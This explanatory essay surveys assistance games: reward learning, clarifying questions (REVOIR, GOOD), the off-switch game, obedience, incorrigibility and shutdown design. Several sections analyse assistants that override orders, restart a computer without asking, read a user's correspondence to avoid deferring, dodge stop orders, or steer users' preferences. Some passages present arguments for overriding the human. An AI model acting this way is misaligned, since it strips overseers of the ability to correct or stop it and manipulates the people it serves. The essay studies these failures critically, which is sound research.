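Small experiments have produced this kind of help. In *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019), one program was told which of two kinds of object was worth collecting, and a helper had to work it out. With the helper, the informed program's average number of actions per episode fell from 29.48 to 3.98, and the reward rose from 5.99 to 9.29 points out of an expected maximum of 10. When the first object was a bad one, the informed program stayed where it was, and the helper inferred from this that the other kind was good. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) describes a similar game in which the assistant earned more of the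 reward than its principal when moving was penalized. In the same study, a trained assistant learned from a human user, who did better with its help than alone. However, programs trained together can develop their own signals, and a helper that relies on them could misread a person who is standing still just to read a message.

Some evidence is hard to use in a strict two-phase design. In his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah points out that a reward inferred from the present state of a room has a "status quo bias". People have already arranged the room as they like it, so the inferred reward strongly favours leaving everything alone. A robot that only maximised this reward would be little use for tidying up. Shah proposes using the inference as a starting belief, which the robot revises as it interacts with the person.

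An assistance game is equivalent to reward learning if all the communication comes before all the physical work. An ideal joint assistant should therefore do at least as well as a two-phase one, since it can follow the two-phase plan whenever that plan is best. The size of its advantage depends on the task, and on some tasks it has none.

### When separation costs nothing

Control engineers faced a similar choice long before anyone wrote about assistance games. A controller often can't observe the exact state of the machine it steers, so it has to estimate the state and also decide what to do. In a *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* problem, the state x, the control u and the measurement y follow

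xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + noise, yₜ = C·xₜ + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the control. The best controller is then

uₜ = −Kₜ·x̂ₜ,

where x̂ₜ is the current estimate of the state and Kₜ is exactly what it would be if the controller could see the state. This property is called *certainty equivalence*. One team can build the estimator and another the control rule, and the combination is still optimal.

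A heating system shows why this works. Suppose an assistant sets the temperature for a guest who would like either 19 or 23 degrees, with equal probability. Her discomfort is the square of the difference between the temperature u and the one she wants, θ. On average it is

E[(u − θ)²] = (u − 21)² + 4.

The 4 is the variance of θ, which is the same for every setting, so the assistant should choose 21 degrees, just as it would if it knew for certain that she wanted 21. To make this choice, it needs only the average from the learning phase.

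This holds only if the choice of temperature has no effect on what the assistant learns. Suppose the guest's only sign of discomfort is that she puts on a jumper when the room is at least three degrees colder than she likes. At 21 degrees she never reacts, so the assistant loses 4 points every night and learns nothing. At 20 degrees it loses 5 points on average the first night, but it learns which temperature she wants, because she puts on the jumper only if she prefers 23. It loses nothing from the second night on. Setting the room to 21 is therefore better for a single night, but over a week the assistant loses 28 points by keeping it at 21 and only 5 on average by starting at 20.

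In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum used the term *dual control* for problems in which the same action both steers the system and provides information about it. Exact solutions are rarely practical because the planner has to consider every belief it might later hold. Engineers usually use approximations, such as a certainty-equivalent controller that occasionally makes a small test move.

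The pie example also fails the conditions because the assistant cannot compromise between fillings. It can choose a temperature between 19 and 23 degrees, but no filling is the average of apple, blueberry and cherry. Joining the phases therefore helps little when the assistant can aim between the possible goals and will learn equally fast whatever it does, and helps much more when the goals are distinct and the person's reactions depend on what the assistant tries.

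### Why engineers might keep the goal model separate

In a two-phase design, the learned reward function exists before anything acts on it. An engineer can use it to score test cases, notice that it gives a high value to erasing family portraits, and correct it without changing the planner. This is harder with a joint policy. A robot that makes a crust and then stops may be keeping its options open for Alice, or it may just have learned to pause after making a crust.

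Lawrence Chan ran into the problem while working on the bandit study by Chan and colleagues, as he recounts in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. His robot was helping a person who was still learning her own preferences, so in principle it had to keep a probability distribution over *her* probability distribution over rewards. Standard solvers for partially observable problems worked poorly on anything that large, so Chan trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next and tracked the person's beliefs implicitly. He also ran a standard solver for hours to confirm that the network's policy was optimal in some of the environments, which was possible because they were tiny. Chan now thinks that formal models like this one were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings.

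The advantage of separating learning from acting is easy to exaggerate, though. A large reward model is itself a neural network, and engineers can test its scores more easily than they can understand the reasons for them. A joint design can also keep an explicit estimate of the goal, as AssistanceZero does by predicting the finished house.

### Influencing what is learned

An assistant that acts while it learns can affect what it learns. If some goals are easier to satisfy than others, it may gain by steering its learning towards an easy one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this using the example of a child who asks one parent whether to go into banking or medicine and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child earns 10 points if the answer is "banker" and 1 point if it is "doctor".

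Whether the child can take advantage of this depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child knows about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
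| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function R is a fact about the environment μ, and the history h of actions and observations only helps to reveal it:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

When the parents agree, their shared opinion is such a fact, and asking either of them uncovers it. Learning is *unriggable* if no policy π can change the result on average. In symbols,

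Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

has to be the same for every π, where e(h) is the average of the reward functions that the agent might adopt after history h. In the last row of the table, the child chooses a career by choosing a parent, so very little learning is taking place.

Riggable learning can lead to a choice that is worse than an alternative by every standard under consideration. Suppose the mother lives far away, and visiting her takes 2 points off the child's score whatever career the child takes up. Measured by the banker's reward, asking the mother gives 8 points and asking the father gives 10. Measured by the doctor's reward, asking the mother gives −1 and asking the father gives 1. Asking the father is better by either measure. But a child who asks the father becomes a doctor and scores 1, while a child who asks the mother becomes a banker and scores 8, so a child who maximises the final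 score visits the mother.

Unriggable learning isn't always safe either. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% with or without the swap, so the learning is unriggable. The program still does better by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

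Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse for a large enough set of environments. They also propose making any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent adopt the reward function it would have learned under some fixed policy, whatever it actually does. The child would have to work out what answer it would have received if a coin toss had decided which parent to ask, so visiting the mother would no longer help. This is difficult because the agent needs a good model of conversations that never took place.

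### A correct model removes the incentive

Assistance games offer a different protection. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that these games remove the incentives for deception that training from human feedback can create. In a standard game, the goal θ is fixed before the first move. If the assistant also has the right prior and the right model of how the person behaves, Bayes' rule guarantees that for any action,

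Σ P(response) × P(θ | response) = P(θ).

The assistant's belief after the response, averaged over the possible responses, equals its belief before, so it can't expect to push the belief in a convenient direction. The learning is uninfluenceable, in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues.

The results depend on the model being right. Suppose a travel assistant gives a 40% probability that its user wants a direct flight. If it asks a neutral question, she answers correctly 90% of the time. If it asks "You'd rather fly direct, wouldn't you?", she says yes 95% of the time if she wants a direct flight and 80% of the time if she doesn't.

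| Question and interpretation | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, interpreted correctly | 86% | 7% | 40% |
| Leading, interpreted correctly | 44% | 14% | 40% |
| Leading, interpreted as if it were neutral | 86% | 7% | 75% |

An assistant that understands that the question is leading has little reason to ask it, because it would learn hardly anything from the answer. An assistant that takes the answer at face value will raise its belief by 35 percentage points on average, just because of how it worded the question.

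If the assistant uses the same wrong model to interpret her answers and to predict them, it has no reason to ask a leading question on purpose. It expects her to say yes only 42% of the time, so it goes wrong only by accident. But the part that plans might have learned by trial and error that this wording usually gets a yes, while the part that interprets answers makes no allowance for that. In that case, if direct flights are easier to book well, the assistant has a reason to ask the leading question every time. The child in the career example is in the same position, because the child knows what each parent will say and accepts either answer as the truth.

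Getting the human model right is difficult. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, Shah described research on using deep learning to discover people's biases from their behaviour, instead of assuming that people act optimally. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to such a network, so it needs assumptions that don't come from the behaviour.

### Preferences that the assistant can change

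Even a perfect model of the person doesn't settle the matter if the assistant can change what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to allow for this. In their version, θ can change along with the state of the world:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The assistant's action a affects both the next state s′ and the person's next set of preferences θ′. (They use θ broadly, to include beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges things.)

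In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal if the system stops. The ordinary Bob rates being shown this material at −100, while the conspiracy theorist rates it at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, and doing nothing to the ordinary Bob is worth 0, then showing him conspiracies at all of H steps is worth

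−100 + 100 × (H − 1).

This is positive whenever H is greater than 2. Over ten steps it is 800 points, so the system accepts one bad rating and collects nine good ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

A two-phase design, which learns Bob's preferences at the start and keeps to them, avoids the problem if he starts out as the ordinary Bob. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracies so that he stays one. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

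Separating learning from acting therefore removes the reason to change Bob's preferences, but it can create a reason to stop them from changing. Treating his preferences as part of the state doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide whether to count his ratings from before or after the change. That choice can't be made from the numbers alone. If the action were giving Bob piano lessons, which he hated at first and later loved, the same −100 and +100 would look like a good reason to continue.

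Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for an AI that assists people whose preferences change. Each objective either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the only acceptable action was to do nothing. The comparison uses worked examples, so it shows what each objective would reward but not how often such influence occurs in real systems. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change without having a theory of how to do it.

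### Where training from human feedback fits

Developers usually train a language model from human feedback in two phases. They first fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, typically using the noisy-rationality formula for two options with β equal to 1. They then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Developers can collect new comparisons and repeat the process, which makes it an alternating design, but the tuning in each round still treats the current reward model as final.

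But a model trained in two phases doesn't have to behave like a robot that learns first and acts later. In the TalkRL interview, Shah distinguishes how engineers train a system from what the trained system does, and says that human feedback can produce either kind of behaviour. As in the pie crust example, a coding agent might set up the parts of a program that don't depend on the choice of database, ask the user which database she wants, and then finish the job. The agent may have learned to do this simply because the people who compared answers preferred it.

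The timing of the feedback also matters. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a user, again called Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it learns to soothe her worries about her health because that scores better than continually encouraging her to eat well. By the end she eats badly and is truly satisfied. A rating from her at that point would be sincere, but the assistant would have spent months influencing her. An outside rater who read the conversations would not have been influenced in the same way, though he would probably know less about what Alice originally wanted.

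Developers could instead reward each answer separately, so that the assistant gains nothing from changing Alice's mind over several months. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon helps with some incentives to influence people but can create others. Rewarding answers separately also removes part of the benefit of learning while acting, because the assistant gets little reward for asking a question if its value lies in a better answer later.

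## When the assistant should ask, wait or defer

A question takes up some of the user's time, and it helps her only if the answer leads the assistant to do something better. The value of a question is the expected gain from acting after the answer instead of before it, less the cost of asking:

value of asking = E[ max over a of E[U(a) | answer] ] − max over a of E[U(a)] − cost.

Here U(a) is what action a is worth to the user, and the outer average is over the answers she might give.

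Suppose a user has two appointments on Friday and tells her assistant to cancel "the Friday thing". The assistant gives a 70% probability to the dentist and 30% to a dinner. Cancelling the right one is worth 10 to her, and the wrong one −10. Cancelling the dentist without asking is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the assistant asks, it will cancel the right one, which is worth 10, so asking is better if the burden of answering is less than 6. If a mistake is worth only −1, because she can easily restore the appointment, acting without asking is worth 6.7 and the limit falls to 3.3.

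The answer removes about 0.88 bits of uncertainty in both cases. An assistant that asks until it is, say, 90% sure would therefore ask in both, even if asking lowered the payoff by 5 and was worthwhile in only one of them.

Asking is also less useful when the answer is less reliable. If the user reads the question in a hurry and answers correctly 90% of the time, following her answer is worth 8, and the limit falls from 6 to 4. If she answers correctly only 70% of the time, following her answer is worth 4, the same as the assistant could get without asking.

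An assistant can also learn what the user wants by acting, if the user can correct the result. Suppose the right result is worth 10 points, and the assistant has a 70% chance of producing it without asking. A question takes away 1 point, and a correction takes away 2 but repairs the mistake completely. Asking first is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, and acting first is worth 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4. But if each mistake also does 5 points of lasting damage, acting first is worth only 10 − 0.3 × 7 = 7.9, and the assistant should ask.

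The assistant can also learn what the user wants by waiting. She may be about to delete one of the appointments herself, in which case the assistant learns the answer after a short delay. Watching her may not be enough, because the same action can suit two different goals, as in the block game from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

### Putting the calculation into a language model

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this calculation into an assistant called REVOIR. A language model first lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The scores serve as a rough posterior. To evaluate possible questions, REVOIR uses a language model to simulate how a user with one of the listed intents would answer. It updates the scores after each simulated answer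 and estimates how good its best action would be. It makes a similar estimate for acting at once, including any correction the user might offer. It asks only if asking has the higher estimated value after subtracting penalties.

In one test, REVOIR answered ambiguous questions from a set of 2,000, with another language model as the user. When its first answer was final, REVOIR gave more correct answers than assistants that reasoned step by step without an explicit belief. Two alternatives used the same kind of belief. One chose clarifying questions by how much uncertainty they would remove, and the other asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. Both were about as accurate as REVOIR, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model.

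When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR was the most accurate method. In a comparison using a smaller model, it was also the only method that needed less help in total, counting both questions and corrections. Ordinary reasoning did not produce this behaviour. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think it spent the extra effort on writing a better answer.

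The second test was a simulated kitchen in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when it had other users' profiles as examples, and 49.5% without them. A model trained to ask useful questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked did about as well as REVOIR without examples, but asked eleven times as many questions.

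These results support judging a question by what its answer would change, at least with simulated users. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic grader about its quality in 41 of 57, so the measurements are somewhat noisy. REVOIR looks only one question ahead. If learning both a user's budget and her dates would change the booking, but learning either alone would not, it may ask about neither. In the kitchen, it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it could not make the pie crust first and ask about the filling later.

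### Goals that take shape in conversation

REVOIR assumes that the user has one intent throughout the conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and replaces the assistance game's hidden preference θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change. A shopper might begin by looking for cake ingredients, settle on a vanilla cake for twelve, and then add that it must contain no dairy. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

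Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals after each exchange, remove those that no longer fit, and rank the rest. In one version, the model compares the sets two at a time and says which is likelier. The winner gets two points for a win and the loser two for a loss. If both look likely, each gets a win, and if both look unlikely, each gets a loss. GOOD then calculates

score = wins / (wins + losses),

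and acts on sets that have a high score and enough comparisons to make the score reliable. A set that won three comparisons and lost one would score 6 / (6 + 2) = 75%. The score measures how well a set did against the other candidates, which is different from the probability that it is what the user wants.

In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison ranked the right answer first every time when the list of 20 candidates was sure to include it, while asking a model directly succeeded 56–63% of the time. When a model had to come up with the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. GOOD is therefore much better at choosing among goals than at proposing a missing one. In the shopping example, if "no dairy" isn't among the candidates, better ranking won't stop the assistant from adding butter to the cart.

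Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on shopping, household and coding tasks with simulated users, comparing it with assistants that kept no list of goals and used either the full conversation or a summary. In each type of task, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both alternatives, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The result is encouraging but modest, since the best configuration could differ from task to task. Language models did the grading, and in a small check their scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the household robot. The written list of goals may be useful in itself, because a user could read it and strike out any that were wrong.

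### The off-switch game

When an assistant has an action in mind, the simplest question it can ask is whether to go ahead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this situation to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent that, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

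- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. This is worth E[U] on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational human lets the robot act only if U is at least zero, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the value of acting or of switching off. The robot's incentive to wait is

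Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = min( E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)] ).

The value of waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm. This is because waiting has no downside here and the person's response is perfectly reliable.

The result depends on the human's decision being related to U. If lightning were as likely to hit the switch before a good action as before a bad one, the robot would learn nothing from the strike and would have no reason to leave the switch exposed.

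Human judgment is somewhere between perfect and random. Suppose an action's utility U is +10 with probability 0.95 and −5 otherwise, and the human wrongly allows or blocks the action 20% of the time. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 5 = 7.55, because she loses more by blocking good actions than she saves by blocking bad ones. The table shows how this changes with the robot's confidence.

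| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.40 |
| 95% | 9.25 | 9.50 | 7.55 |
| 99% | 9.85 | 9.90 | 7.91 |

At 60% the robot should wait even for the human who errs. At 95% it should wait only if she errs less than about 2.6% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

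They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′ is its slope, which measures how closely her decisions follow U. A correction is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is how much the robot gains because corrections are not random, and the second is how much it would lose if they were. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the assumption of a normal distribution and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, regardless of its beliefs or the form of the human's irrationality.

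A robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it less sure of everything so that it will defer more makes it less useful. The loss is greater when the robot has many actions to choose from, because it is then more likely to propose the wrong one.

### When an order is a mistake

The same reasoning applies to orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a game in which a human orders an action in each round and the robot decides whether to follow the order. They define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as

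E[ reward of the robot's action − reward of the action ordered ].

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has a correct model of the human and infers her preferences from all her orders so far does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. It does better than the obedient robot if she sometimes orders the wrong thing.

Suppose a traveller has told her assistant to book an aisle seat on each of nine flights. On the tenth, she orders a middle seat at the same price. Her earlier orders are good evidence that she prefers the aisle, so the new one is probably a slip. If it is, booking the aisle would serve her better than following the order.

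In simulations, the robot's advantage grew as it saw more orders, and it became less obedient until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. The robot took longer to learn what people wanted when they made more mistakes, but those people eventually gained more from it.

Now suppose the traveller is flying with her young son, who has the window seat. If the assistant's model includes the type of seat but not who sits next to whom, her sensible order still looks like a mistake, and the assistant separates her from the child. In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary at first, but it eventually learned the right preferences. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including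 too many features in a robot's model rather than too few.

They also propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing features that matter to the human. Suppose a robot acts on the preferences that make the human's orders most likely, without any prior belief about those preferences. It should obey the first order it sees if any preferences its model can represent would make that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys every order during a trial period, ten orders in the experiments, and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it been the first. If it would have refused many of them, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying. This robot did better than one that skipped the test when features were missing, and just as well when the model was complete.

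The test might not reveal that the son is missing from the assistant's model. It flags orders that no preferences in the model could explain, but even with an incomplete model, there may be a wrong explanation for every order. For example, if the assistant knows about seats and prices, it can explain any single order for a middle seat by supposing that the traveller likes middle seats.

### The problem of fully updated deference

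In the off-switch game, the assistant defers to the human because it expects to learn something from her decision. Critics point out that once it expects to learn nothing more from her decision, it has no reason to wait, even if it is still unsure about some things. They call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

The table above shows that the incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. With a human who never errs, waiting is worth 0.25 more than acting when the robot is 95% sure, but only 0.05 more when it is 99% sure. If the delay reduces the payoff from waiting by 0.1, the robot waits in the first case and acts in the second. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a general version. If sending messages reduces the payoff at all and the assistant is certain what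 the human wants, deferring is never its best choice, even if the human is perfectly rational.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot that is 95% sure can learn the sign of U with certainty by reading the human's correspondence. Reading it and then deciding alone is worth 9.5, while waiting for the human who errs 20% of the time is worth 7.55. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that this kind of deference depends on what information is available as well as on how well calibrated the assistant is.

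A defender of the approach can accept all this and reply that an assistant with accurate beliefs overrides the human only when this serves her better on average, so she would lose by insisting on an off switch. Even an assistant that understands her tastes perfectly can have good reason to wait, because she may know things about the world that it does not. I see no error in this reply when the assistant's model is correct, but people want an off switch mainly for the case where the model is wrong.

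### When the assistant's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a small example. A robot can take a risky action or a safe one. The value of the risky action depends on a preference θ, which only the human knows and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot unknowingly has the wrong formula for the risky action's value.

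| θ | True value of the risky action | Value according to the faulty robot | Value of the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −50 | 54 | 1 |

The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends. But it rates the risky action as better whichever value θ has, so nothing the human tells it about θ changes its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result of the game is −1.05.

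Adding an instruction to stop doesn't help, because stopping is worth 0 and the faulty robot calculates an expected value of at least 2 for continuing. The theorems about deference assume that the robot's posterior is correct, but this robot's posterior is wrong.

Carey then considers a robot that must stop when told to, regardless of what it has calculated. The human can now order the safe action and then order the robot to stop. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. This works until the robot finds a way to avoid the place where she can give the order. A faulty robot will do this because it expects to lose a lot by being stopped.

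Rewarding the robot for stopping creates new problems. If the reward is large, even a robot with the correct formula will stop, and the human gets nothing from it. The reward could instead equal what the robot expected to earn by carrying on, which is called *utility indifference*. The robot then accepts the stop order if avoiding it would reduce its reward even slightly. But it will avoid the order if it can gain a little by doing so, perhaps by using the switch's parts for something else.

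The test for missing features does not catch some of these errors. Suppose a robot's model treats two different actions as one, and the human always orders the better of the two. The robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, but then performs the worse action every time, so it never stops if stopping was the better action.

One response is to give the assistant a richer model, so that it is uncertain about more things. Carey objects that it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take far too much computation. He prefers a small module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The system would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. Carey thinks such a system could probably still be described as a player in an assistance game.

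*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the related criticism that the off-switch result assumes an assistant that is already trying to serve the human's preferences, and building one is an unsolved problem. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system pursuing it accepts being shut down.

### When each side knows something different

Even a perfectly rational human can make a bad decision if she can't see what the assistant sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where the human and the assistant each have only their own observations, which may not reveal the full situation.

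In an invented example, an assistant can restart a user's computer to install an update. The assistant knows whether the update fixes a serious security flaw, and the user knows whether she is on a call. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | She is free | She is on a call |
|---|---|---|
| The update fixes a serious flaw | +8 | +2 |
| The update is minor | +3 | −3 |

Suppose the assistant always asks whether it may restart, without saying how serious the flaw is. When she is on a call, she refuses, because as far as she can tell a restart is worth −0.5 on average. The average result is (8 + 3) / 4 = 2.75. If the assistant restarts without asking when the flaw is serious, and asks only about minor updates, the average rises to (8 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 3.25.

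The assistant now has a reason to bypass her even though she makes no mistakes. It could remove that reason by telling her about the flaw before it asks, since she would then approve the restart even during a call. The explanation takes some of her attention, and it works only if she understands and believes it. When an assistant knows far more than its user, going ahead without asking may often be quicker.

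### Choices that a person cannot rank

A person's decisions can also look unreliable because the assistant asked her the wrong kind of question. Benavoli and colleagues consider someone with two values and no fixed way of trading them off. Suppose a user is comparing two jobs. The first scores 8 for being near her family and 4 for pay, and the second scores 2 and 9. If she has to pick one, she combines the scores using whatever weights come to mind. With equal weights, the first job wins 6 to 5.5. If the next day she gives family a weight of 40% and pay 60%, the second wins 6.2 to 5.6.

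An assistant that assumes she has a single scale of value will interpret the reversal as noise. It may conclude that her judgment is poor, and in the off-switch game it then has less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers collect much of the data for training language models in this way, by making people choose between two answers without letting them say they can't compare them.

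One solution is to let the person say when she can't compare the options. The assistant then learns two utility functions instead of one, and prefers an action only if it is better by her actual standards. Deferring to a rational person is then again never worse than the alternatives. This result is slightly weaker than it may seem, because when the options are incomparable, the assistant has no best action either. The assistant may also defer more often, since two utility functions are harder to learn than one.

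Keeping track of uncertainty also affected whether the assistant deferred. In 1,000 simulated problems, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from, an assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while assistants that kept even a rough posterior sometimes did.

### Giving the stop instruction priority

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues want the assistant to stop when told to stop and otherwise to carry on, without trying to influence which instruction it gets. They do not rely on uncertainty alone to achieve this. One option is to add a bonus for following the instruction, but any finite bonus fails if enough tasks remain. If the bonus is 100 and each remaining task is worth 10, an assistant with eleven tasks left gains more by ignoring the order to stop than by obeying it.

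They instead use a *lexicographic* ranking, in which the assistant first compares actions by whether they follow the stop instruction and considers the value of the task only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh the instruction. They suggest building this ranking in because an assistant might not learn it correctly from examples of people's choices.

Such strict priorities cause trouble when the rule is vague or the outcome uncertain. An assistant that gave absolute priority to never killing anyone could not drive a car, because every journey carries some risk. An instruction to stop is much clearer, and engineers can often prepare for what follows, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. They still have to give priority to the right instruction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem in terms of requests made in specified circumstances, which would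 allow a carmaker to exclude the toddler's requests.

An assistant that defers because it is uncertain has a reason to check with its user even in cases its designers didn't anticipate. This helps prevent everyday mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong appointment, when the assistant is uncertain and the user can answer easily. But the assistant uses its own model to estimate how much it could learn by checking. If it is 99% sure that a user wants her photos erased, and estimates that she often taps the wrong button, it can treat her attempt to stop it as another mistake. For her to be able to stop it in that case, it must be required to obey her however certain it is.

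## Dividing control between a person and an assistant

Besides deciding whether a task continues, a person and an assistant have to divide control of each step. When a person uses a robot arm to pick up a cup, she can steer while the assistant gives advice, the arm can follow a mixture of their commands, or the assistant can take over. These arrangements differ in how much harm a wrong guess about her goal can do. She can ignore bad advice, but she has to counteract bad steering when their commands are mixed, and she may be unable to correct the assistant during a takeover.

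### Advice

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2023) studied an assistant that only makes suggestions, of the form "have you considered doing this?" It starts without knowing the person's reward function or the biases that might make her turn down good suggestions, and it has to learn both during a single task.

The assistant models each of her decisions in two steps. She first picks an action of her own by the noisy-rationality formula. She then compares it with the suggestion, and switches with probability

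P(switch) = exp(β × gain) / (1 + exp(β × gain)),

where the gain is how much better the suggestion seems to her than her own choice.

Suppose a person is choosing between a cup of tea and a cup of coffee. The drink she wants is worth 2 to her, the other is worth 0, and β is 1 in both steps. Without help, she picks the drink she wants 88% of the time. A good suggestion raises this to 99%, and a bad one lowers it to 78%. An assistant that is only 60% sure what she wants can still help a little by suggesting its best guess, since she then gets the drink she wants 90% of the time. If it picked up the cup for her, she would get the drink she wants only 60% of the time. In this example, taking over is better than advising only when the assistant is more than 98% sure.

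De Peuter and Kaski tested the method on two tasks with simulated people. In the first, a person plans a day trip by choosing from 100 places that differ in subject, location and admission price. About half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding anything more than 500 metres from the current route. If a person rejects a museum across town, she may dislike museums or she may be anchored. The assistant keeps probabilities for both explanations and, when it plans its next suggestion, considers how much her reaction would reveal.

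After 18 or more interactions, people who received advice had better trips than people whose assistants learned their preferences and then chose for them. When the advising assistant could also change the trip directly, this advantage appeared from the eighth interaction. Assistants that assumed either that everyone had an anchoring bias or that nobody did performed worse from about the eleventh interaction.

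In the second task, a simulated manager decides how much of each of three products to make each day. Unsold stock costs money to store, and running out loses future customers. The managers are too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand, to varying degrees. The table gives the average total reward over 50 days.

| Kind of help | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Takes over by default, but sometimes hands back a decision | 163.1 |
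| Watches ten decisions, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Advises, and sometimes acts directly | 175.0 |
| Only advises | 185.5 |
| Takes over, knowing the true reward function | 187.6 |

Advice alone came close to what a perfectly informed assistant could achieve, but the manager had to make all 50 decisions. The mixed version was best for a manager willing to make between 19 and 49 of them. Letting the assistant run the business on its initial guess was best for a manager who wanted to make hardly any.

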